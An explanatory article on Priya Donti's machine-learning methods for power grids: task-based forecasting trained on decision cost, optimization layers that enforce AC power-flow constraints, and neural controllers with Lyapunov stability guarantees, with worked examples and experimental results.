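# Priya Donti's work on building physics and hard constraints into neural networks

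## Why power grids need neural networks that obey hard constraints

Priya Donti is an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She develops machine learning for electric power grids, especially those that get much of their power from sun and wind. According to an MIT profile, she earned a doctorate combining computer science and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded the nonprofit Climate Change AI while she was there, and joined MIT in September 2023.

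Donti builds a grid's physics, equipment limits and decision problems into neural networks. Three of her methods do this for different parts of an operator's work: task-based learning (2017) for forecasting, neural policies with stability guarantees (2021) for control, and DC3 (2021) for choosing low-cost generator settings.

### What a grid operator does

Utilities store very little electricity, so power stations generate it within seconds of its use. AI for Climate Action's *Introduction to Power & Energy Systems* (2026), a slide deck from an MIT course, compares the grid to a tandem bicycle. To hold a steady speed, the riders must push exactly as hard as the load resists. The bicycle's speed corresponds to the grid's frequency, which Britain's control room keeps at 50 hertz, as Ahmadi notes in *Volta programme*. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.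 The momentum of their heavy rotors softens a brief mismatch. Solar panels and batteries have no such rotors, so a grid that relies on them has less time to recover from a mistake.

As Donti points out in *3 Questions*, a January 2026 MIT News interview, customers do not tell the grid operator in advance how much power they will use, so the operator has to forecast demand, along with the output of solar and wind farms. It then decides which generators to start and how much each should produce, which engineers call dispatch. Total output must cover demand plus the power lost as heat in the lines. Every line and generator must stay within its limits, and the system must be stable enough to return to balance after a disturbance. The operator also plans for the loss of a line or a power station, and corrects for forecast errors in real time.

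In idealized form, dispatch is the problem of choosing generator outputs and voltages to minimize cost, subject to the physics of alternating current and the limits of the equipment. This is known as AC optimal power flow (ACOPF). The power on a line depends on products of voltages, which makes the problem non-convex, so a solver that improves its answer step by step can get stuck on one that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. *Safe, Robust, and Generalizable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Donti, gives a typical size of 1,000 to 14,000 variables and a deadline of milliseconds for online control.

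Classical solvers miss that deadline because they start from a guess and refine it over many rounds, each of which requires solving a large system of linear equations. In *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems*, her slides for a 2025 talk, Donti reports that IPOPT, a standard solver, took 0.949 seconds on a test grid of 57 buses (junctions where lines, generators or customers connect). Operators therefore use approximations that are faster to solve, such as DC optimal power flow, a linearized version of the problem. Donti told MIT News that these approximations are often wrong, and that adding more renewable power makes them less accurate.

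### Fast answers that a grid cannot carry out

A neural network does most of its computing in advance, while training on many patterns of demand. It then turns a new pattern into generator settings in a single pass. According to Bronevetsky, an ordinary network ran 500 times as fast as the solver IPOPT on a 118-bus grid, but its solutions were worse. One problem, shown in Donti's slides for a 57-bus grid, is that the ordinary network violated the balance equations by 0.19 at worst and 0.03 on average, while IPOPT's error rounded to zero. A real grid cannot violate these equations, so if an operator applied such settings, the actual voltages and flows would differ from the predicted ones and might exceed what a line can carry.

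The requirement that supply equal demand plus losses is a *hard constraint*, a condition that every output must satisfy. An output is *feasible* if it satisfies all of a problem's constraints. The usual way to push a network towards feasible outputs is a *soft penalty*, a term that increases the training loss when an output violates a constraint. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

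A toy case shows why a penalty may not be enough. One generator serves a demand of d megawatts at a cost of c dollars per megawatt, and the loss for an output g is

cg + λ(d − g)²

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives d − g = c/(2λ). With c = 20 and λ = 10, the best output under this loss is 1 megawatt short of demand. Raising λ to 100 cuts the shortfall to 0.1 megawatts, and no finite weight removes it. A penalty on the absolute gap, λ|d − g|, would close it here for any λ above 20. But a network has to fit one function to thousands of demand patterns and leaves a little error on most of them, and neither penalty puts a ceiling on the error for the next pattern.

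*Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) lists two alternatives to penalties. The first is post-processing, which repairs the network's output, for instance by moving it to a nearby feasible point. The second is to make the repair a layer of the network, so that the training loss is computed on the repaired output. Donti works mainly on the second, which she calls *optimization-in-the-loop* learning.

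### Training through a solver

Making a solver part of a network complicates training, which uses derivatives to adjust the network's parameters. Each derivative measures how much the loss would change if a parameter changed slightly. An ordinary layer is a formula, so its derivative follows from calculus, but a solver is a loop that runs until an equation holds. One can differentiate every round of the loop, though the memory and time required grow with the number of rounds.

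Implicit differentiation avoids this by using only the equation and its solution. Suppose a network outputs θ, and a solver then finds the z for which

z³ + z = θ.

At θ = 2 the solution is z = 1, however the solver got there. To learn how z responds to θ, differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to θ:

3z² · dz/dθ + dz/dθ = 1, so dz/dθ = 1/(3z² + 1).

At z = 1 this is 0.25, so raising θ to 2.1 should raise z to about 1.025. Solving the equation again gives 1.0245.

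Gradients can now pass through the solver during training. If the desired value of z is 0.8 and the loss is (z − 0.8)², then the loss rises by 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 per unit of z, and by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 per unit of θ, so the network should lower θ. Lowering θ from 2 to 1.9 reduces z to about 0.975 and the loss from 0.040 to 0.030.

With many variables, the equation becomes g(z, θ) = 0, and the derivative of z with respect to θ is −(∂g/∂z)⁻¹ ∂g/∂θ, where the partial derivatives are matrices. The formula requires that the solver has found a solution and that ∂g/∂z is invertible there. In the toy equation, ∂g/∂z is 3z² + 1, which is never zero, but in a real grid the matrix is not guaranteed to be invertible at every operating point.

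For a grid, g can be the power-flow equations, with the generator settings as inputs and the voltages as unknowns. An optimization problem can be treated the same way, because its solution satisfies a set of equations called the KKT conditions, which Donti differentiates in her slides. Her abstract for a 2021 talk describes applying such "implicit layers" to demand forecasting, fast power-system optimization and provably robust control, the areas her three methods address.

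### Donti's argument for building the physics in

Donti's public case for this work begins with the consequences of errors. She told MIT News that people can usually correct for slightly wrong chatbot text in their heads, but a mistake of the same magnitude in optimizing a grid can cause a large blackout. She told Latitude Media that machine learning finds the predominant patterns in data, and that being right most of the time is fine for labelling images but not for running a grid, where the one time it fails "blacks out your grid."

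Power grids constantly absorb small errors. *Climate Change and AI*, a 2021 report for the Global Partnership on AI with Donti among its lead authors, describes a British demand forecast that the control room uses even though its average error half an hour ahead is 200 megawatts. Reserves and automatic controls cover the difference. Errors become dangerous when they exceed what these can cover or occur in the wrong place. An overloaded line can disconnect itself, which shifts its power onto neighbouring lines and may overload them too. Donti also expects the margin for error to shrink as spinning generators retire, as she explained in *How AI can make the U.S. power grid supersmart*, a podcast interview with TAE.

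Her next premise is that the physics of the grid is known. Engineers can write down how power flows, how much a line can carry and how fast a generator can change its output, whereas nobody can write down equations for what makes a photograph a picture of a cat. Donti describes this to MIT News as an opportunity, because a network need not learn from data what people already know.

The physical laws are known, but the numbers that go into them are less certain. Local distribution grids have few sensors, and Donti says on the podcast that academics without realistic data are partly "shooting in the dark" about what real grids require. ACOPF also leaves out some complications, which a neural network built to satisfy its constraints will not necessarily handle. The MIT course slides list uncertain demand, decisions that span several hours, equipment outages and dynamic stability among them.

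She concludes from these premises that developers should design models to respect the physical constraints "so that we can credibly deploy them". One could accept both premises and still prefer to use a network without built-in constraints and have a conventional solver produce the final answer. The course slides mention work of this kind, in which a network supplies the solver's starting point or predicts which limits will matter. The answer is then as feasible as the solver can make it. The case for building the constraints in therefore depends on speed and quality. A separate repair uses up some of the time that the network saved, and a network trained without the repair may produce outputs that are expensive once repaired. Experiments are needed to measure how much building the constraints in improves speed and quality.

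### Language models on power-flow problems

One direct way to test Donti's contrast between chatbots and grids is to give language models the grid problem. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six open models, four with 8 billion parameters and two with about 32 billion. Each query described a grid of 14, 30 or 118 buses as structured text, and the model had to write out generator outputs and voltages without a solver or any other tool. Every experiment used 1,000 queries. The researchers checked whether each generator and each voltage stayed within its limits, and whether power balanced at each bus.

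Between 55 and 60% of the checks passed, almost regardless of the model. The breakdown is worse than that figure suggests:

| Check (14- and 30-bus grids, models without further training) | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Generator limits | 99.9–100% |
| Voltage limits | 98.4–100% |
| Power balance at a bus | 0.1–11.7% |

Limits make up about 60% of the checks, so a model that fills in plausible values that don't obey the physics scores about 60. Fine-tuning on solved examples improved the answers' formatting and brought their values closer to the solver's, but did not change the overall score. Reinforcement learning that rewarded satisfied constraints raised one model's share of balanced buses from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-bus grid, but lowered it from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-bus grid. On the 118-bus grid, the smaller models produced no readable answers before fine-tuning.

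A dispatch is feasible only if power balances at every bus, so these averages are far from usable. The experiment supports part of Donti's premise, that an answer can have the right format and reasonable-looking numbers and still be physically impossible. It did not simulate what would happen to a grid that followed such an answer. It also tested small models doing long arithmetic unaided, and Bernier and colleagues acknowledge that this partly tests calculation rather than reasoning. If a model wrote and ran solver code, the solver would enforce feasibility.

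### What operators need besides feasible answers

Donti presents constraints as only one part of reliability. According to the notes on her March 2026 talk, a model must also cope with unusual inputs, work across different grids, cooperate with other controllers and leave room for human operators. Some of these requirements conflict. Bronevetsky says that learned solvers sometimes find better solutions than traditional ones on synthetic problems, apparently because training tunes them to a particular range of grids and conditions. If so, they will probably do worse outside that range. Donti's group has built two benchmarks to test for such weaknesses. PFΔ tests power-flow approximations on changed network layouts and on cases close to infeasible, and RL2Grid tests reinforcement learning on reconfiguring a grid's connections.

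Donti told Latitude Media that after a misprediction contributes to an incident, a regulator will often want to know what went wrong inside the model. She considers it an open question whether models must become interpretable or whether auditing their outputs would be enough. A layer that solves the power-flow equations helps a little, because an engineer can recognize what it computes, but the layers that feed into it remain opaque.

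Better models could leave human operators less prepared for the cases they still have to handle. On the TAE podcast, Donti compared this to aviation, where pilots learn how a plane behaves partly by doing routine work. If automation handles 99% of cases, people may lack the intuition for the remaining 1%.

### Use by grid operators

No published account describes a grid operator using any of the three methods. The MIT profile says her fast method for optimizing grids is "not yet deployed", though it has attracted operators' attention.

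Pillay's (2025) TIME profile, *Priya Donti*, credits Donti with a demand forecast that Britain's grid operator uses and a voltage-estimation algorithm on trial in parts of the United States. But the GPAI report attributes the British forecast to the operator, then National Grid ESO, and the nonprofit Open Climate Fix, and Donti credits Open Climate Fix on the podcast. The forecast used a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a type of neural network for time series, and cut the previous system's error by two thirds at 30 minutes ahead and by half at 48 hours. The American trial probably concerns the method that Donti and Liu describe in *Matrix Completion for Low-Observability Voltage Estimation*. That method also uses known physics, filling in missing measurements with the help of power-flow constraints, but it estimates the state of a grid and does not control one.

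Forecasting is further along in practice than optimization and control because a forecast affects the grid only when somebody acts on it. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reports that the British control room now also uses a solar forecast from Open Climate Fix to decide how much reserve to buy. On the podcast, Donti calls forecasting tools "very mature" but says "we're nowhere near" that point with optimization and control. She wants developers to prove new methods on simple simulators, then on harder ones, and finally on a digital twin (a simulation fed with live data from the real grid) before an operator lets the methods control anything.

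## Training forecasts for the decisions they serve

Grid operators usually schedule generation in two separate steps. They first fit a model to predict demand as accurately as possible, then run an optimization program to find the cheapest schedule for the predicted demand. Fitting the model this way doesn't account for how forecast errors affect the schedule. A forecast that is 100 megawatts too high keeps some generators running unnecessarily, while one that is 100 megawatts too low may leave customers without power, but squared error penalizes both errors equally.

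In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) proposed training a forecasting model on its *task loss*, the actual cost of the decision made with its forecast. This can help because real models make errors, and training on the task loss prioritizes reducing the errors that most affect that cost. A perfect model would gain nothing, because correct probabilities already lead to the best decisions.

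### A less accurate forecast can give a better schedule

Suppose an operator must choose the generation z for a single hour, in gigawatts, before knowing the demand y. Each gigawatt of shortage costs 50 and each gigawatt of excess costs 0.5:

cost = 50 · max(y − z, 0) + 0.5 · max(z − y, 0)

These are the penalties from the 2017 scheduling experiment, without its quadratic term. Scheduling slightly more saves 50 per gigawatt if demand is above z and wastes 0.5 per gigawatt if it is below. The two effects balance when demand stays below z with probability 50/50.5, or about 99%, so the operator should schedule the 99th percentile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many will sell. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on the field that grew out of such work, derives the same kind of percentile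 rule.

Let true demand follow a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and spread (standard deviation) 0.1. Three forecasts then lead to these schedules:

| Forecast mean | Forecast spread | Schedule | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.13 |

The model with the right mean but half the true spread is overconfident. It schedules too small a margin, so demand exceeds supply in 12% of such hours instead of 1%. Shifting its mean to 1.12 raises its expected squared error from 0.010 to 0.024 but restores the best schedule. Grid operators sometimes make this kind of correction by hand. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) reports that operators in California may deliberately adjust load forecasts to secure more ramping capacity.

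Correcting the spread would work as well here as shifting the mean. Both produce the same schedule, so they have the same task loss. In larger problems, shifting the mean may not be enough. Liu cites counterexamples with several products in which no choice of one predicted value per product leads to the best decision.

### The training loop

Training on the task loss repeats five steps:

1. The network takes in features such as yesterday's demand and tomorrow's temperature forecast, and outputs a probability distribution for demand.
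2. A solver finds the schedule z* with the lowest expected cost under that distribution, subject to the constraints.
3. The training program calculates what z* would have cost given the demand that actually occurred.
4. It computes how that cost would change with the network's parameters θ, using the chain rule: ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂z* · ∂z*/∂θ.
5. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the cost.

The hard part is ∂z*/∂θ, the response of the best schedule to a change in the forecast. Donti and colleagues obtain it by implicit differentiation of the KKT conditions. These require that the schedule satisfy every constraint, and that no small permitted change reduce the expected cost. They also attach a multiplier to each constraint, which measures how strongly it holds the solution back and is zero for a limit that the schedule does not reach. With linear constraints, and as long as the same limits bind,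 differentiating the conditions gives

H dz + Jᵀ dν = −dg and J dz = 0.

Here H contains the second derivatives of the expected cost, J contains the coefficients of the binding constraints, dν is the change in their multipliers, and dg is the change in the cost's gradient caused by changing the forecast. Solving these linear equations gives dz.

In the one-hour example, no constraint binds and the equations give dz = dμ, so raising the forecast's mean by 0.01 raises the schedule by 0.01. At the overconfident model's schedule of 1.12, the average cost changes by 0.122 × (−50) + 0.878 × 0.5, or about −5.7, per extra gigawatt. Training therefore raises the mean until the schedule reaches 1.23.

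If the previous hour's output is fixed at 1.0 and generators can add at most 0.1 per hour, the solver schedules 1.10 for all three forecasts in the table. The limit binds, so J dz = 0 forces dz to zero, and this hour provides no gradient for training the forecast. In a full-day problem, the solver could prepare by raising output in earlier hours.

This ramp limit is a hard constraint that does not depend on the forecast, so every schedule obeys it however bad the forecast is, provided that a feasible schedule exists and the solver converges. Constraints that involve the uncertain demand are not guaranteed to hold, and Donti and colleagues suggest moving them into the objective as soft penalties. The scheduling problem also penalizes shortages rather than forbidding them, so a schedule can obey every ramp limit and still leave customers short of power.

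### Three experiments

Donti and colleagues first tested task-based training on synthetic data, so they knew the true distribution. In the simulated problem, a company orders stock before learning the demand, which depends on observed features, and pays for orders, surpluses and shortages. The researchers compared task-based training with maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the data most probable, and with a "policy" network that maps features to an order without forecasting demand. They repeated the comparison for ten sets of true parameters, with 1,000 test cases each.

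When the true model was linear, a linear model fitted by maximum likelihood gave the lowest costs. Task-based training gave the lowest costs in the other cases. Its advantage was clearest when the true model was nonlinear and the forecasting model was linear, and so could not match it with any parameters. Maximum likelihood performed very poorly there, while task-based training found a different linear model whose errors cost less.

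In the second experiment, the researchers scheduled generation for each of the next 24 hours, training on seven years of real grid data and testing on the following 1.75. Over ten runs, the task-trained network's average loss was 38.6% lower than that of a network trained to minimize root-mean-square error (RMSE), although the RMSE network forecast demand more accurately. The task-trained network's loss was also 8.6% lower than that of a network whose training gave more weight to examples with higher losses, a method with highly variable results. A pure policy network could not learn the ramp limits, and performed badly even when the researchers ignored violations of those limits.

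The 38.6% gain is in a loss that counts mismatches between generation and demand but not fuel, so it is not a saving on the cost of electricity. The problem also leaves out power lines and voltages. The RMSE baseline assumed normally distributed demand with a spread that did not change from day to day. The one-hour example suggests that a better estimate of the spread could achieve some of the same gain without task-based training, but the experiment did not test this.

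In the third experiment, a battery bought and sold electricity over 24 hours based on a price forecast. The objective combined trading profit with two other goals: keeping the battery near half full, so that it could serve other markets, and avoiding rapid charging, which wears it out. The researchers tried four weightings of these goals, with ten runs each (lower is better, and a negative loss is a net gain):

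| Weight on staying half full | Weight on gentle charging | Loss, RMSE network | Loss, task-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.45 ± 4.67 | −2.92 ± 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.96 ± 4.85 | 2.28 ± 2.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 131 ± 145 | 95.9 ± 29.8 |
| 35 | 15 | 173 ± 7.38 | 170 ± 2.16 |

The task-trained network had the better average every time, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its results also varied less between runs, which Donti and colleagues attribute to hedging against price spikes. An operator who cares about reliability may value this consistency more than the better average.

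### Fitting a forecast to one task

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (2017) asked how well a model trained for one task would handle a slightly different one. This matters for power grids, whose constraints change whenever a line or generator goes out of service.

In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) ran such a test by changing the constraints after training. In one problem, a model predicted travel costs on a small road grid and a solver chose the cheapest route. When the researchers swapped the start and the destination, existing task-trained models became much worse, and a model trained on squared error held up best. It also held up best on a portfolio problem, but by a smaller margin. The result reversed on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most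 valuable items that fit a capacity limit. When the capacity was cut by 40%, the model trained on squared error deteriorated more than the task-trained ones.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain the failures. For smooth convex problems with uncertain costs, as long as the same constraints bind, the task-loss gradient is the prediction error without the parts that cannot affect the decision, rescaled by the curvature of the objective. Training therefore leaves those parts uncorrected, and they can affect the decision if a new constraint is added. Donti and colleagues had noted that in practice one would typically train on a weighted mix of task loss and likelihood, which partly rewards general accuracy. Another option is to keep training as conditions change. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) proved the first performance bounds for doing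 so when both the data and the objective shift over time, and tested their algorithms on a knapsack problem.

### Whether training finds a good model

A second reviewer was mainly concerned that the paper gave no convergence guarantee. Even if the network could represent the true distribution, the paper didn't show that training would find it or produce the best decisions.

Rychener, Kuhn and Sutter supplied part of the missing theory in *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2023). Training converges to a point where the expected task loss has zero slope if the loss and the decision rule are smooth with bounded gradients and the training steps shrink at a suitable rate. That point gives the best decisions only if it is a global minimum and the network is flexible enough to represent the best rule. The smoothness condition can fail in scheduling because the schedule's response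 to the forecast changes abruptly when a ramp limit starts to bind.

They also showed how an optimization layer can keep training from reaching the best decision. Suppose the best decision is the point (0, 0.5), and the last layer is a projection that replaces any output outside a circle of radius 1 with the nearest point on the circle. If training starts outside, moving the output straight towards the circle does not change the projected decision, so the gradient has no inward component. The output moves around the circle until the decision settles at (0, 1), with every decision feasible but a final loss of 0.25 instead of zero.

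Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) say in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* that flat regions like this one, next to sharp drops, often make training on task loss alone unstable. They use the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss to guide the early updates and then reduce its influence, with promising results on three problems.

How much data the method needs depends on how wrong the model is. Elmachtoub and Lam (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that with enough data and a model class that contains the truth, fitting the model first and optimizing afterwards outperforms training on the task. The linear inventory case had shown the same pattern. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, extended the comparison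 to limited data and models that are wrong to varying degrees. They measured regret, the extra cost over the best possible decision. With a wrong model, regret approaches a limit above zero as the data grows, and this limit is never higher for task-based fitting than for maximum likelihood. Task-based fitting also approaches its limit faster, at a rate of 1/n in the number of samples n, compared with 1/√n in general for maximum likelihood. When the model is nearly right, the two limits almost coincide, and maximum likelihood can do better because its estimates are less noisy.

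Demand models are never exactly right, and Donti and her co-authors knew that the normal distribution in their scheduling experiment was wrong. But if a model is wrong enough, it may be better not to use one. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) reports that when the model is severely wrong relative to the noise in the data, choosing the decision with the lowest average cost on past data beats fitting a model, whether the model is fitted for accuracy or for the decisions it leads to.

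Donti emphasizes the rare failure that causes a blackout, so average cost may also be the wrong target for a grid. In *Gen-DFL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that decision-focused methods have struggled in high-dimensional and risk-sensitive settings. They train a generative model to sample bad outcomes more often and prove a better bound on worst-case performance.

### Beyond convex problems

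The same reviewer objected that the method needs a convex problem. After the authors replied, the reviewer called the work an important contribution and raised the score, but still wanted experimental evidence that the method would be useful for non-convex objectives.

Even some convex problems, such as linear programs, are hard to train through. The solution of a linear program usually sits at a corner of the feasible region. Small changes in predicted costs leave it there, so the derivative is zero, until a larger change makes it jump to another corner. Researchers work around this by adding a small quadratic term to the objective or by training on a smoother substitute for the task loss. Lee and colleagues added a quadratic term for the knapsack problem, which is non-convex because each item is either in or out. They trained on a relaxed version that allowed fractions of items and tested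 on the original. With up to 10% noise in the item values, their model's regret was 0.49% of the optimal value, compared with 2.33% for a model trained on squared error.

That is some of the evidence the reviewer asked for, but the knapsack objective is linear and its constraints are known in advance. Liu reports that statistical guarantees cover a much smaller class of problems than existing algorithms do, and that nonlinear objectives and uncertain constraints remain difficult.

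Power-system applications have mostly used convex problems. Xu and Teng list nine earlier studies, eight with linear programs and one with a quadratic program, and none used a grid with more than 14 buses. The main obstacle was computing time, since training repeatedly solves and differentiates an optimization problem for every example. Xu and Teng's software reuses earlier solutions and leaves non-binding constraints out of the derivative calculation. On a 118-bus grid with a 24-hour horizon, it cut the time for one pass through the training data from 38.65 to 9.55 minutes, with operating costs close to those from the older software. They describe this as the first demonstration at that scale with an exact solver used during training. The dispatch problem was still a convex quadratic program, which cannot represent the AC power-flow equations that make ACOPF hard.

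## Neural controllers with proven stability

A schedule sets generator outputs in advance. During operation, automatic controllers correct deviations in frequency and voltage within seconds. A badly designed controller can make a deviation grow until equipment disconnects. Engineers who need a proof that this cannot happen use *robust control*. They bound how far the real system may depart from a simple model, then design a controller that works for every disturbance within that bound. The proofs usually require a linear controller, whose action is a fixed matrix times the state, and such controllers can perform poorly under ordinary conditions.

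Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The resulting controllers are flexible and nonlinear and often perform better, but the method gives no proof that they are stable. On a conference poster, Donti, Roderick and colleagues call this lack of proof a "dealbreaker" for systems such as aeroplanes and power grids. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (2020), a paper for the 2021 ICLR conference, they combine deep reinforcement learning with robust control. They use robust control to work out which actions are safe in each state, and train a neural network to choose among them.

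### Lyapunov functions

Let the state x list the system's deviations from its desired operating point, so that the controller's goal is to bring x to zero. A *Lyapunov function* V(x) is an energy-like measure of the distance from that point. It is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. Donti and colleagues require that

V′ ≤ −αV

where V′ is the rate at which V changes over time and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so the system returns to equilibrium exponentially. The condition concerns only the present moment, so a controller can enforce it one action at a time without predicting the whole trajectory.

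### From a disturbance bound to a safe action

The construction starts from a model of the form

x′ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

Here u is the control action, and w is everything the linear part leaves out, including outside disturbances and modelling errors. The designer knows the matrices, but knows only that w stays within the bound. Since w can depend on x and u in any way, the real system may be nonlinear.

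A convex optimization program then finds a linear controller u = Kx and a matrix P for which V = xᵀPx satisfies the decay condition under every allowed w. It is also designed to yield a low quadratic cost, which penalizes deviations and control effort.

With V settled, Donti and colleagues derive the set of all actions that satisfy the decay condition in a given state under the worst allowed w. This set always contains Kx, so it is never empty. If D = 0, meaning that the disturbance bound does not depend on the action, the set is described by a single linear inequality:

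2xᵀPBu ≤ −xᵀ(2PA + αP)x − 2‖GᵀPx‖ ‖Cx‖

The left side is the action's effect on V′. On the right, the first term accounts for the system's own drift and the required decay. The second accounts for the worst disturbance, which has the largest allowed size and pushes in the direction that raises V fastest.

The last layer of the controller projects the network's output û onto the safe set. If the inequality is written as ηᵀu ≤ ζ, with η = 2BᵀPx and ζ for the right side, the projection is

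u = û − max(0, (ηᵀû − ζ)/(ηᵀη)) η.

This leaves a safe output unchanged and moves an unsafe one the shortest distance to the boundary of the set. If the bound does depend on the action, the set is still convex but there is generally no such formula. Donti and colleagues wrote an iterative solver for that case and trained through it by implicit differentiation.

The projection operates during both training and use, and the proof does not depend on the network's weights. Donti notes in her 2025 slides that it holds "even for a randomly initialized neural network". An earlier paper, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), described a similar "Lyapunov safety layer" with a closed-form projection, but that formula relied on a linear approximation of the constraint, whereas the inequality above is exact for D = 0.

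### A one-dimensional example

Consider the system x′ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|. Without control, any deviation grows. Take V = x² and a required decay rate of α = 1. Then V′ = 2x(x + u + w), and at x = 1 the worst disturbance is w = 0.5. The decay condition becomes

2(1 + u + 0.5) ≤ −1, or u ≤ −2.

If the network outputs −1, the projection changes it to −2. In the worst case the state then moves at 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so V′ = −1, the required rate. Without the projection, the state would move at +0.5 and V would rise. If the network outputs −3, the projection leaves it unchanged because V′ is already −3 in the worst case.

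At any other state, the controller must push towards zero with a force of at least 2|x|, even when the actual disturbance helps. The network has more freedom when there are several actions. With two, such as a battery's current and a solar inverter's, a single inequality still leaves the network free to vary how much each contributes.

This projection blocks part of the gradient whenever it changes the network's output, as does the projection onto a circle that Rychener and colleagues studied. When the action is a single number, this projection blocks the whole gradient. Donti and colleagues train the network to learn a correction to the linear controller Kx, which is already safe, so training can start from a reasonable controller.

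### Five simulated systems

Donti and colleagues tested the method on a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, a microgrid, and two randomly generated systems. In the microgrid, the controller sets the currents of a storage device and a solar inverter to limit voltage and frequency deviations.

They trained the projected networks in two ways. One used a planner that knew the true dynamics, and the other used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that did not. After training under ordinary disturbances, they tested each controller under similar ones and then under attack. The attack used gradient search to find a disturbance within the bound that raised that particular controller's loss as much as possible. The table gives average losses over 50 runs (lower is better):

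| System | Test | PPO, no projection | Robust linear | Projected, planner | Projected, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | Ordinary | 21 | 253 | 69 | 33 |
| | Attack | unstable | 1009 | 1111 | 2321 |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | Ordinary | 82 | 199 | 69 | 80 |
| | Attack | unstable | 1900 | 1855 | 1669 |
| Cart and pole | Ordinary | 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| | Attack | 172.1 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 16.3 |
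| Quadrotor | Ordinary | 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| | Attack | 137.6 | 64.8 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | Attack | unstable | 0.99 | 7.68 | 8.91 |

Under ordinary disturbances, both projected networks beat the robust linear controller on all five systems. They also remained stable under every attack, during and after training, whereas the unprojected networks became unstable early in training.

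The projection can make ordinary performance worse. On the quadrotor, a planner-trained network had a loss of 2.5 without it and 11.0 with it. On the microgrid, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.60 without it and 0.61 with it.

Under attack, the projected networks did much better than the linear controller on the quadrotor, but on the microgrid their losses were eight to nine times as high. The proof limits how slowly V may fall, not the loss. The loss also counts control effort, which the safe set does not cap. On the microgrid, the planner-trained network's loss was 0.12 lower than the linear controller's in ordinary runs but 6.69 higher under attack. If more than about 1.8% of runs resembled the attack, the linear controller would have the lower average loss. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) proposes neural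 controllers with a guarantee on long-run performance as well as stability.

In her slides, Donti lists the amount of computation required as the method's downside. When D = 0, running 50 test episodes of the random system in parallel took 0.73 seconds with the projection and 0.61 without it. When D ≠ 0, the projection increased the time from 0.62 to 15.13 seconds, and training with PPO took 19 hours instead of less than two. Robust model-predictive control, an older method that solves a new optimization problem at each state, took 825 seconds to run the test episodes.

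### What the proof assumes

The disturbance bound has to be correct. In the one-dimensional example with the action −2x, V can fall more slowly than required if disturbances exceed the assumed bound of |x|/2, and it can rise if they exceed |x|. For the microgrid, Donti and colleagues drew the bound's matrix C at random rather than measuring it, so the experiment tests the algorithm and not the safety of a particular grid. For the cart and the quadrotor, they fitted the bounds to the linearization error at a grid of sample points, and they call bounds obtained this way "potentially slightly inexact".

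The form of the bound also matters for power grids. If D = 0, the largest allowed disturbance shrinks to zero as the system approaches equilibrium, but a power station can fail even when frequency and voltage are at equilibrium. For disturbances that do not shrink, the paper offers a variant based on H∞ control, which limits the total effect of a disturbance relative to its size and guarantees convergence only when there is no disturbance. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, allow any disturbance within a fixed range. Their controllers provably keep the state inside a chosen region, a weaker guarantee than returning to equilibrium, and their method scales to systems with more than 50 state variables. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) does without a bound and derives its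 guarantee from a finite number of sampled trajectories, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

For a nonlinear system such as the quadrotor, the linear model's error stays within the bound only near equilibrium, so the system must start close enough that it never leaves the area where the bound holds. A system whose V keeps falling cannot leave a region of the form V ≤ c, so the proof requires such a region to contain the starting point and fit inside that area. Donti and colleagues chose the area by running an ordinary linear controller from 50 starting points and drawing a box around the states it reached. They say this heuristic ensures the condition only approximately. The quadrotor started within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of level.

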